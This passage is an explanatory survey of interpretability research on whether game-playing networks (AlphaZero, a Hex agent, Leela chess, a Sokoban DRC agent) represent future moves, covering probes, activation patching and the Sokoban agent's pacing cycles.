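AlphaZero's opening play changed over the same stretch of training. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over White's twenty first moves. After about 25,000 steps, the probability of the standard moves 1. d4 and 1. e4 rose quickly, and between 25,000 and 60,000 steps the combined probability of four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. Later refinements took hundreds of thousands of steps and depended partly on chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four training runs came to give about 90% probability to one of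 Black's main defenses, while the other two settled on a different one.

Before seeing the measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, judged games between copies of the network from different stages of training. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material, the one from 32,000 had a solid grasp, and later copies differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king. The concepts entered the value estimate in the same order. Concepts and play therefore developed together, but McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes measure correlation and cannot show that the concepts caused the moves.

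### A mate threat as a hint of look-ahead

One of the concepts was whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move. The probe's accuracy for this concept rises with depth in the network. McGrath and colleagues took this to mean that the network models the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, and concluded that training had produced "at least a single-move lookahead". They had reason to expect this because the policy's training target comes from a search, which indirectly pushes the policy to predict the consequences of its moves.

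"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also decomposed the network's activations into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. Some of these patterns showed where pieces could move, and one, in the third block, corresponded to the number of enemy pieces that could reach each square. Each convolution passes information only between neighboring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a bishop's moves along a long diagonal.

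In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation made its largest errors, it rated White higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play it out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next, and the probe had apparently picked this up.

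The mate-threat probe is the best evidence of look-ahead in the probing work, but it is still weak. A mate threat is a fact about the current position, and a network can partly infer it from other features. Positions with a mate threat usually have an exposed king and an enemy queen nearby, while many positions without one do not, so a probe using only those features would beat chance by a fair margin. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from something that tends to accompany it. Even if the network represents the threat itself, that is only information about what could happen next. The probe doesn't show which move the network expects, or whether that expectation affects its choice.

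### Hex: what the network encodes and what it can use

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) paired probes with tests of play on an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, which never move afterward, and win by building an unbroken chain between their own two edges of the board. Human players learn a stock of useful shapes, the simplest of which is the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner fills the other.

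The researchers probed for nine such concepts in every layer and at 21 stages of training. For each concept they generated 2,500 boards, some with the shape and some with the same pieces scattered at random. As a baseline, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the shapes. They then trained a probe on the scrambled boards and subtracted its accuracy from that of the original probe.

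A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so they also built 100 boards per concept on which the agent had to use the shape to win. On a bridge test, the opponent plays into the bridge, and the agent loses unless it answers in the other cell. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the shapes that help their owner. It did worse with *dead cells*, which cannot affect the outcome no matter who fills them. It wasted moves on them in about a quarter of those tests, possibly because a wasted move does no harm in a game that is already won.

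During training, the agent began to improve at using the shapes before the probes began to improve at finding them in the network. With search, the agent also passed more tests earlier in training than the policy network did alone. Lovering and colleagues concluded that the search discovers a concept first, and that the network then absorbs it as training pulls the policy toward the search's choices. The order could have been the reverse, with the network learning the shapes from the results of games and passing them on to the search.

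This fits the idea that one pass imitates the conclusions of a search, but it doesn't show that the network looks ahead during that pass. Someone once worked out that the two pieces in a bridge connect whatever the opponent does, and a player who knows the shape doesn't need to repeat the calculation. A network that learned bridges from its search may likewise have learned only to recognize the shape.

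The study's other main result is that probes found short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. A shape counts as short-term if it is already connected to the edges of the board, so that using it wins at once, and as long-term if it is useful but not yet decisive. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need information from the whole board, and so more layers, or may be close to the output because they decide the move directly. Both kinds are arrangements of pieces on the current board, so the result doesn't show that any layer represents moves further into the future than another.

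They also list the study's limits. They did not alter the network's representation of a shape to see whether its play changed. In every test that required a winning move, the agent has to interrupt an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so a cruder rule might pass some of these tests, although scores differed between concepts.

### Teaching grandmasters from lines of search

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) came closest to studying planning, because they looked for concepts that explain sequences of moves. They noted that earlier probing of AlphaZero "did not consider search and move sequences". They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero has and humans lack, and to teach them to strong players.

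They started from AlphaZero's search. In a given position the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. For each such pair, they ran the network on every board along both lines and looked for a list of weights, *v*, that solves

```
minimize ‖v‖₁   subject to   v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)   at every depth t
```

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's activations on the board *t* moves down the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the same for a rejected line. Minimizing the sum of the absolute weights keeps *v* sparse. The solution is a direction in activation space that scores higher all along the line AlphaZero chose than along the rejected one, and the researchers treated it as a candidate for the idea behind the choice. They also allowed for the reverse, in which AlphaZero chooses a line to avoid something.

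The researchers tested each candidate concept by using it to select example positions, training a weaker copy of AlphaZero on some of them, and checking whether the copy then chose AlphaZero's moves on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from AlphaZero's games did not describe them better than activations from human games.

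They also tested whether such directions influence play, using known strategic themes for which they had puzzles. Shifting the network's activations toward a theme's direction made it solve more of that theme's puzzles, and the effect was largest for the directions that had best captured their themes. This causal intervention, which the Hex study and McGrath and colleagues lacked, shows that the network uses at least some of the information in these directions.

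Four grandmasters took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. Three players saw only 36 puzzles each and one saw 48, about 12 or 16 per phase, so the rise from 38% to 44% amounts to a single puzzle. There was no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's explanations, and a "correct" answer meant AlphaZero's own move, so the players may partly have learned what kind of move to expect.

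One of the puzzles shows an idea that reaches several moves ahead and would count as a plan by any ordinary standard. White can develop a bishop to e3 at once, as the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move matters later, in a line where White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better in that line because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

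But the search produced this plan. The activations *z*⁺(*t*) come from running the network on boards that the search had already reached, one at a time. The experiment shows that the network's activations for related positions along a good line have something in common, but not that its activations for the first position represent the later positions.

### How much of a clue it was

Strong play without search made look-ahead plausible, but it led to almost no testable predictions about the network's internals. Even if it was a sign of look-ahead, researchers in early 2024 could not have inferred from it how many moves ahead the network represents, or whether it represents the opponent's replies at all. If they had found no future moves represented in Leela, a large store of patterns would still have explained its strength. The thinking-time gain in Sokoban was a better clue because it at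 least required the network's stored state to improve between steps.

It is also unclear how far findings from one engine apply to another. AlphaZero's and Leela's policy networks both learned from tree searches, but AlphaZero's solved 56% of the puzzles and Leela's solved 89%, so training on a search evidently doesn't guarantee that a single forward pass captures much of it. The mate-threat result concerns AlphaZero, while the argument from playing strength is much better for Leela, so the two can't be combined into one argument about either network.

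Some behavior suggested that planning was limited or absent. Lovering and colleagues mention ladders in Go, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board in a long series of nearly forced moves. Human beginners learn to read ladders to the end, but AlphaZero-style programs that were otherwise extremely strong appeared unable to do so. One would expect this pattern from good heuristics, or from look-ahead of only a few moves.

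None of the three groups probed a network for a specific future move and then intervened on what they found. McGrath and colleagues considered editing activations but warned that this might push the network into states unlike any that occur in play and make its later layers produce nonsense. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues both probed and intervened on Leela, and found representations of future moves inside it.

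## 2024: future moves found inside Leela's chess network

Jenner and colleagues first reported their results in June 2024 and published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference later that year. They asked whether Leela's network picks its moves only by recognizing features of the current board, or also works out later moves. Earlier research gave some reason to expect only the former. It suggested that networks like Leela's, in which each layer adds its result to a running total, tend to sum many shallow computations, which is consistent with a large collection of heuristics.

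### A network with a place for every square

The Leela network in this study is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, and Leela's network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. Its 15 layers update these lists in turn. The network has about 109 million weights, roughly as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It learned from the results of tree searches that an earlier model had run.

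For each square, the input gives the piece there and whether it belongs to the player to move. It also marks every other square that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn how a knight or a bishop moves.

Squares exchange information through *attention heads*, 24 in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes how much square *i* should take from square *j*:

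```
score(i, j) = (Q h_i) · (K h_j) + s(i, j)
A(i, j)     = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(score(i, k))
update at i = Σ_j A(i, j) · (V h_j)
```

Here *h* is a square's list of numbers, and *Q*, *K* and *V* are learned matrices. The term *s*, which is specific to Leela's design, adjusts every score using the whole board. The equations omit a final learned map that follows the last line. If *A*(*i*, *j*) is close to 1, the head's output for square *i* comes almost entirely from square *j*. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such entries, or about 1.5 million across all 360 heads.

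After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the numbers on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). This led Jenner and colleagues to hypothesize that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

The researchers had to modify the network slightly before testing this. Leela normally takes in the current position and the seven before it, and inventing a believable history for every altered position would be awkward. Leaving the history out usually made little difference, but sometimes it changed the output a lot for no clear reason. They therefore trained the network a little further until it behaved the same with or without a history. The new version solved puzzles as well as the original and was competitive in games against it.

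Leela's network plays well enough to make the question of whether it plans ahead interesting. A Lichess bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela policy network, without search, is rated above 2600 in fast games, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best human players.

### Choosing puzzles by which network solves them

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their method with a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the first move's target square is g6 and the third's is h4.

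They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with the best continuation for both sides, at least three moves long. Many such puzzles are easy to solve by recognizing a familiar pattern, so the researchers brought in a second, much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if it met all of these conditions:

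- The weak network gives none of the player's correct moves more than 10%.
- Leela gives every one of them at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total. The first condition removes puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. The second requires Leela to solve the puzzle, because the methods look for one particular line of play inside the network. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and there would be no way to know which one to look for. The third requires the opponent to have only one good reply, because with two, the player's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose.

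In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves have the same target square, compared with 47% of the original set. This is usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, as on g6 in the example. The effects that Jenner and colleagues found are generally much weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles.

They did not tune the thresholds to improve their results, but they decided to filter with a weak network after some early experiments. In a post about the project, Jenner recalled that the first results on tactical puzzles were promising but noisy, often with small effects, and became cleaner as soon as the weak network screened the puzzles. The numbers below therefore describe positions in which look-ahead was especially likely to show up.

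The weak network also helped choose the altered positions for activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a run on an altered position. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes: adding or removing a pawn, or moving another kind of piece to an empty square. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2, a drop that would take a probability of 10% to about 8%. The program discarded changes that greatly improved the player's position, since these often just created a better move, such as taking a free queen. From the rest, it chose the change that least affected the weak network's choice of moves.

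In the example, the two boards differ on h6, probably by an added pawn. A pawn there would block the rook on h4 from attacking the black king, preventing checkmate. The knight sacrifice looks equally attractive on both boards unless one considers the third move.

### The square where the third move lands

Jenner and colleagues then ran Leela on each original puzzle many times. In each run, they replaced the network's internal values for one square after one layer with those from the altered board, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell.

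In the early layers, the most important square is the one that differs between the boards, because nothing else differs yet. In the middle layers, it is often the target of the third move. In the last layers, it is the target of the first move, because the output depends directly on that square. In the example, the most important square changes from h6 to h4 and then to g6.

At layer 10, replacing the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Suppose the move had a probability of 50%. Its odds are then 1 to 1 and its log odds are 0. After the change:

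```
log odds = 0 − 1.88 = −1.88
odds     = exp(−1.88) ≈ 0.153
p        = 0.153 / (1 + 0.153) ≈ 0.13
```

Replacing a single square in a single layer lowers the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%, a drop of about 1.9 in log odds. The same change has less effect on the probability when Leela is more confident, since a move at 90% would fall to about 58%. The altered board as a whole takes the right move from at least 50% to below 10%, a drop of at least 2.2 in log odds. The single replacement therefore produces much of the smallest drop that a permitted alteration of the board could cause.

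As a strict comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maxima average 0.55 at layer 10, which would only lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%. If the third move's target were just one of several busy squares in a tactical position, its effect should not have exceeded the largest of the others by so much.

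In a transformer, g6 can read from h6 directly, so the information did not need to pass through h4. The h4 square is the same on both boards, yet by the middle layers the numbers stored there differ in a way that affects whether Leela plays the knight to g6. This is what one would expect if the network uses h4 to represent something about the rook's later move.

In *38.3*, a podcast episode about the paper, Jenner told Filan (2024) that some of the filtered puzzles showed no effect. The researchers could explain many of these cases individually, but he granted that this might not persuade a reader. When there was an effect, it was often large, cutting a move's probability from 50% or 60% to around 10%.

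Jenner and colleagues don't know why the squares involved in the opponent's reply are not especially important, even in puzzles where the reply lands somewhere other than the first move's target. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best answer may not make the first move look any worse. They also don't know why the information is on the square where a piece will land and not on the one it will leave. Jenner mentions an attention head that seemed to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team didn't study it systematically.

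### Heads that carry information between moves

If information about the rook's move to h4 affects the choice of the knight's move to g6, something in the network must carry it from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues searched for what carries it by patching the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

In this head, the entry that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square is the largest of all 4,096 entries in 29.8% of puzzles, compared with about 0.02% for an entry picked at random. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time", because it goes from a later move's square to an earlier one's.

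The researchers then set only that entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take it from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. The entry is one of about 1.5 million attention entries, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the result. In most puzzles, though, the log odds fell by less than 1.5, either because other heads carry the same information or because Leela's choice depends on it less.

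The evidence for this route comes almost entirely from positions with a sacrifice. In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, patching L12H12 has a much smaller effect, and zeroing its other 4,095 entries does more harm than zeroing the one between the first and third targets. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do a different job in these positions. They also tested whether it passes information to the second move's target instead, and found an even smaller effect. Their other results hold for both groups of puzzles, at different strengths.

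Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do after a future move. The researchers examined attention patterns in sample positions and found 22 heads in which squares attend mainly to those a knight's move away, 27 that follow a bishop's lines and 29 that follow a rook's. They call these *piece movement heads*. These heads must also do a lot of ordinary work on the current board, such as registering what a rook attacks. The question was whether Leela also uses them to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

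To test this, the researchers took puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that the move has consequences to work out. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's destination square. They left open the connection to the square the rook would come from, so that the network could still represent the move. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece or blocking a random square had little effect.

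The comparison with other types of piece is the more convincing of the two because it shows that Leela depends specifically on the lines the piece would have from a square it has not yet reached. Interfering with a rook's destination might do more harm than interfering with a random square simply because the destination is often connected to more of the fighting on the board. But if that were the whole explanation, cutting the bishop and knight connections of the third move's target should have done harm as well.

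The NeurIPS version repeats these experiments using the network's estimate of its winning chances instead of its move probabilities. The results are similar, which Jenner and colleagues expected because the two outputs share nearly all of the network.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching experiments show that the third move's target square holds important information, but not that this information identifies the move. To test whether it does, Jenner and colleagues trained probes to predict where the third move would land. They had first considered probing for the whole future board. Jenner explains that several futures may be plausible, and that a future position can be encoded in many ways, so a simple probe may work with one encoding and fail with another.

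The design of the probe copies what they had seen in L12H12. It receives the first move's target, which one can get from Leela's output, and compares the numbers on that square with those on every square *y*:

```
score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first)
```

The square with the highest score is the prediction. *U* and *V* are learned matrices that reduce each square's 768 numbers to 32. A second probe of the same form uses the predicted landing square to predict where the piece will come from. The researchers trained both probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

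The first probe was right in 92% of test puzzles when it read the network after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. That is well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about the board. The baseline matters because the probe is fairly large. *U* and *V* together have 49,152 weights, compared with 160 for the single-square probes that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, and the training set had fewer than 16,000 puzzles. Accuracy also mostly rises from layer to layer, as expected if the network computes the move gradually.

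A random network is an easy comparison in one respect because it has no knowledge of chess. The paper does not test a probe on the weak network, which would have been a harder comparison because it recognizes many chess patterns but fails these puzzles. If a probe could also read the third move from the weak network, the 92% accuracy would be much weaker evidence of planning.

The probe's 92% accuracy also depends on the puzzles. The filters guarantee that Leela will find the third move when it reaches that position and that the opponent's reply is nearly forced, so the probe has a definite answer to predict. No probe could do this well in an ordinary position, where each side has several reasonable moves.

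This still goes well beyond the earlier probing of AlphaZero, where a probe could detect that the opponent threatened checkmate but not which move the network expected. Here the probe predicts a specific square for a particular future move. It doesn't establish a sequence, though, because apart from the first move, which the network outputs anyway, it recovers only one future move by the player. The paper reports no similar probe for the opponent's reply in between.

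The researchers also had no way to make Leela prefer a particular alternative by writing a different future move into its activations, which would be the strictest test. In the Sokoban work, Bush and colleagues sent the agent along a different route by adding a probe's weights to its activations. When Filan asked whether something similar would work in Leela, Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often ruins Leela's choice of move, but that random changes to the activations have similarly big effects. The Leela interventions instead break the path that information about future moves takes to the output, which shows that the network uses that information.

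### Calculation or a long pattern

A reader who commented on Jenner's post suggested that Leela could produce these results without calculating as a human player does. On this view, Leela has learned the knight sacrifice on g6 as a pattern that spans several moves, together with its exceptions, just as a network might learn the queen sacrifice on g8 described earlier. The exceptions include a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check, and a black knight on g2 that guards h4. A network that has learned all this must check whether h4 is available to the rook. Interfering with h4 would therefore damage its choice of move, and a probe could find that h4 matters, even though the network never plays the moves through and evaluates the result.

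Under the two accounts, the network would behave differently in positions it had not seen in training. A pattern that lacks an exception fails when that exception occurs, while a general procedure for following moves would find the block even if no training game had contained one. Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might learn the block for this exact square, for the whole h-file, for every checkmate by a rook, or for every attack along a line, and each step makes the pattern look more like a general method. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle of this range, mainly because its attention heads do the same work across a broad variety of positions.

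The piece movement heads support him up to a point. They make up a reusable mechanism for finding what a rook on a given square would attack, and Leela appears to apply it to a rook that isn't there yet. A set of separate memorized patterns would not need such a mechanism. But Leela might still use it in a narrow rule, evaluating h4 only in arrangements where it learned in training that h4 is worth evaluating.

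The commenter proposed an experiment to distinguish the accounts. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced checkmate, but leave one type of checkmate out of the examples for the prediction task. A network that follows its own moves to the end should still recognize that type, whereas a network that relies on patterns should play the right moves but fail to predict the checkmate. Jenner thought the answer would depend on how broad the missing type was and how much computation the two tasks shared, so the test might not be conclusive.

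Look-ahead here means using information about future moves to choose the present one, a definition that covers both accounts. Jenner and colleagues' claim also covers both. They claim that Leela represents future moves of the best line and that its output depends on those representations in some positions. They called this "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the June version of the paper and "clear evidence" in the NeurIPS version. The second phrase better describes an argument that combines several indirect experiments.

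The paper leaves open how the network looks ahead. It could start from a desirable later move, such as the rook's checkmate, and look for a first move that makes it possible. It could also consider several first moves and evaluate each by its best continuation. Only the second method would be a form of search, and the puzzles are badly suited to detecting it because each was selected for having a single good line. Jenner told Filan that the researchers had briefly and informally tested a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a winning sequence. Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves but collapsed when they interfered with both. This suggests that the network had represented both winning lines and needed only one of them, but the researchers never tested this systematically. Cruz's 2025 study gives further evidence that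 the network considers more than one sequence of moves.

### What Leela's playing strength had predicted

Jenner writes that, before the project found anything, he was fairly convinced that a network this good at chess and puzzles had to be doing something like search. He expected the evidence to be hard to find because he assumed he would first have to understand how the network works. Signs of look-ahead proved surprisingly easy to find, even with very little understanding of the algorithm.

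The network's behavior supported a correct but vague prediction. The researchers couldn't tell from it where a future move would be stored, and the importance of the third move's target square surprised them. They got the idea of looking at squares from the design of the network's output. The behavior also didn't indicate that the opponent's reply would leave so little trace, or that the clearest route between moves would appear mainly after sacrifices. The network's strength had suggested a more specific prediction to Jenner, that it used some form of search, but the paper could not show this.

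Overall strength may also be a poor guide to how much a network looks ahead. Jenner notes that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game, and that the mechanisms from the paper seemed much rarer in random positions. He told Filan he guesses that some look-ahead is always running but that heuristics often determine the move without it. If so, a network could gain hundreds of rating points from better heuristics without looking ahead any further.

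The comparison between the two networks was a more useful clue because it concerned single positions. But solving a puzzle that the weak network fails does not prove that Leela looks ahead, since Leela has about 280 times as many weights and could simply have learned more patterns. In the filtered puzzles, information could easily have passed straight from the altered square to the first move's target, with no special role for future squares. The prediction that future squares would play such a role could therefore have failed, unlike a general appeal to playing strength.

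The best sign that this clue tracked the mechanism is Jenner's recollection that screening out the easy puzzles made the effects more consistent. The paper gives no figures for the discarded puzzles, so it's unclear how much more often look-ahead occurs in the positions that only Leela solves. It also leaves out every puzzle that Leela fails. The method required this, but it means the experiments can't show whether look-ahead separates success from failure. Sandmann and colleagues later found failures in which the right continuation appeared inside the network. If that happened as often as in successes, solving a puzzle would be little evidence that the network had looked ahead.

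## 2024: the Sokoban agent walks in circles to gain time

In July 2024, a team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, reported that a DRC(3,3) they had trained themselves sometimes walks in a circle before it pushes any boxes. *Pacing outside the box* compares this with people who pace when they are deep in thought. A circle gives the network more ticks before it commits to a push, but each step lowers the score, so training should remove the habit unless the extra computation makes up for the lost points.

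### What the team reported first

The current version of Taufeeque and colleagues' paper describes both the pacing and a set of probes that read a plan from the agent's activations, but earlier versions show that the team found the pacing first. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) presented it at an ICML workshop as *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*. In the post of 23 July, the team called its study a "black-box behavioral analysis" and wrote that the details of the internal planning process "remain mysterious". The team released the trained agents so that others could study their internals.

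The probes appear only in the revised paper, which cites the work of Bush and colleagues as concurrent and credits them with inventing this kind of probe. The team therefore described the pacing before reporting anything about the agent's internals. The two projects were not fully independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of both.

### Repeating the 2019 experiment

The team followed the 2019 design closely, but gave the network smaller images, with one pixel per square. They trained it for about two billion steps, twice as long as in Guez and colleagues' main comparison.

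The replication's DRC has 1.29 million weights and its ResNet has 3.07 million, against about 2 million and 52.6 million in the 2019 paper. Guez and his co-authors confirmed to the replication team that the new networks were comparable in size to theirs and that some of the published counts were typographical errors. The ResNet was therefore probably two or three times as large as the DRC, not 26 times as the published counts imply. The DRC still beat it in the replication, solving 76.6% of medium levels against 59.4%.

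Taufeeque and colleagues then repeated the test of thinking time. Six thinking steps at the start raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, close to the 2019 gain. Comparing the same levels with and without the six steps gives:

| Result | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.9% |
| Solved only without them | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, with more points after thinking | 19.0% |
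| Solved both times, with the same points | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, with fewer points after thinking | 5.3% |
| Failed both times | 16.5% |

With thinking steps, the agent solved nearly 30% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed about 3% of those it would have solved. The test evidently didn't penalize the extra steps, since the agent scored exactly the same with and without them on half of the levels.

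With more time, the success rate leveled off after about six steps and dropped slightly beyond 16, so the network isn't running a procedure, such as exhaustive search, that is guaranteed to improve with time.

Most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the full run. Taufeeque and colleagues measured it as the success rate with the best number of thinking steps minus the rate with none. Even at 100 million training steps, the agent solved only 48% of medium levels without thinking steps. The network therefore learned to use extra thinking steps long before it played well, and much of what it learned later must have improved its play in other ways. The measure slightly overstates the benefit, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. A weak agent also has more failures that extra time can fix.

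A reader of the LessWrong version of *Pacing outside the box* asked what showed that the network used the extra time to plan. The network might instead use it to compute more complicated features of the current board, as a deeper network without memory would. None of the results so far rules this out, and the two possibilities overlap, since a deeper network could also use its layers to plan. Looking at which mistakes the extra time removes helps a little in distinguishing them.

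### Fewer early pushes

In one level from the revised paper, the agent fails if it starts at once. It pushes one box a square to the right, then blocks the only path to a third box's target while bringing a second box to its own. After six thinking steps, it delivers the second box first, which leaves room for the other two.

This mistake comes from moving boxes in the wrong order, and one box ends up blocking another. Marking dead cells would not prevent it, so the extra time must do more than help the network mark them. It might help the network recognize a blocked corridor, or work out the routes of several boxes and notice that they conflict.

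The timing of the deliveries suggests that the same thing happens in many levels. On levels that the agent solves only with six thinking steps, it takes longer to put the first three boxes on their targets when it has those steps than when it doesn't. The two July posts differ slightly about the last box, which arrives sooner according to FAR.AI's post and at about the same time according to the LessWrong version. Both conclude that the agent is greedy by default, taking the nearest points first, and that extra time leads it to delay them when taking them right away would make it fail the level.

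Acting greedily may even be sensible for this agent. The LessWrong version notes that, because every step is penalized, it can be better to solve fewer levels more quickly.

Levels that need more thinking steps also tend to have longer solutions. In FAR.AI's post, the text says that the average length rises with more thinking steps, but the chart's caption says that it does not change. The text is probably right, because the revised paper uses nearly the same caption for a different network, DRC(1,1), and contrasts it with DRC(3,3), whose extra steps do solve harder levels. If the network lays out a route bit by bit, one would expect the gain from extra steps to depend on the length of the solution, but this pattern could also arise because long levels offer more chances to make an early mistake.

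The team also compared the DRC with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. The version they used judged each position by how far the boxes were from their nearest targets. They measured how hard each level was for A* by the number of positions it had to expand. This number had almost no correlation with the number of thinking steps the DRC needed, apart from a weak one toward the end of the range, and Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the two use different heuristics. This is some evidence against an internal copy of A*, but weaker evidence against search in general, because a search with a better heuristic might easily solve the levels that are hard for A*.

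### Walking in circles

The team defined a cycle as any sequence of moves that returns the game to an earlier position, which never helps a Sokoban player. In the small room from the first section, the agent could go up, right, left and down, and be back beside the box after four steps. The board is unchanged and the agent has lost points, but DRC(3,3) has run twelve more ticks.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on the medium levels. Most begin in the first five steps, when the agent has not pushed much and extra computation can still prevent a bad push. In one level, the agent walks back and forth several times before it touches a box, but when given thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box and finishes sooner.

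If the agent circles to gain time to compute, letting it compute without moving should make the circles disappear. Giving it six such thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles that would have begun in the first five steps. In a more exact test, the team stopped the agent just before a cycle of *N* steps and gave it *N* thinking steps, which removed 82% of the cycles.

They also checked whether the agent carried on after the pause as it would have after the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, it passed through the same positions for the next 30 steps, roughly the length of a whole solution. This fits the idea that cycles and pauses both give the agent time to compute, but some of the agreement would occur anyway, because a cycle leaves the board unchanged and many levels have one obvious way to continue. The disappearance of the cycles is better evidence, because cycles unrelated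 to computing time should still have occurred after the pause.

The smaller network, DRC(1,1), which runs only one layer pass per step, also walks in circles. Giving it thinking steps removes a little over 60% of its early cycles.

### What a cycle has to earn

The step penalty in this replication is 0.1, ten times the penalty in the 2019 paper. The agent's scores confirm the higher value. The agent solves 99.3% of ordinary levels, worth up to 14 points each, and averages 10.5 points, so it loses about 3.4 points per level to the penalty. At 0.1 per step that is about 34 steps, but at 0.01 it would be about 340, far more than the game allows.

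A six-step cycle therefore costs 0.6 points, and finishing a level earns 10:

```
cost of the cycle      6 × 0.1 = 0.6
reward for finishing   10
gain needed            0.6 / 10 = 0.06
```

On this simple count, the cycle repays its cost if it raises the chance of solving the level by six percentage points.

The calculation leaves out that solving a level also earns a point for the last box and stops the step penalty, which otherwise continues up to the limit of 120 steps. If the agent would finish at step 30, success is worth about 20 points more than failure, so a gain of three percentage points in the chance of success is enough to make up for the cycle. Thinking can also raise the score on levels the agent would solve anyway. A cycle makes up for its own steps if it leads to a route six steps shorter, and on 19% of the medium levels the agent succeeded both with and without the extra thinking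 but scored more points with it.

Another omission works against pacing, and it is larger. Training discounts every reward by 3% for each step that the agent has to wait for it. Ten points at step 30 count as about 4.0 at the start of the level, and as 3.3 if a six-step cycle delays them. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that a solution takes 30 steps with the boxes delivered at regular intervals, and that a failed attempt delivers three boxes and then runs to the limit. A solved level is then worth about 4.3 points at the start and a failed one about −1.3. If *p* is the chance of success without the cycle and *d* is the gain from it, the agent breaks even when

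```
p × 4.3 − (1 − p) × 1.3  =  −0.56 + 0.83 × [(p + d) × 4.3 − (1 − p − d) × 1.3]
```

Here 0.56 is the discounted penalty for the six steps, and 0.83 is the factor by which the delay scales all later rewards. *d* is about 13 percentage points for a level that the agent would solve 30% of the time, and about 21 for one it would solve 70% of the time.

Six free thinking steps gained only 4.7 points on average, so an agent that paced on every medium level would probably end up worse off. That average understates the value of extra time, because the agent in that test could already pace when it had no thinking steps. But the agent solves almost all ordinary levels, so a cycle there is worthwhile only if it leads to a shorter route. Pacing makes sense for this agent mainly on the minority of levels where it is likely to go wrong.

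This shows only that pacing could improve the agent's score, since training doesn't guarantee that the agent paces only when it helps. To test the role of incentives, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained agents with an extra action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than a move. These agents used it in place of cycles. A step in a cycle and an idle step have little in common except that both let the network run three more ticks. If the agents had no use for the ticks, idling would still have lowered their score, and training should have discouraged it.

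### Cycles that look like accidents

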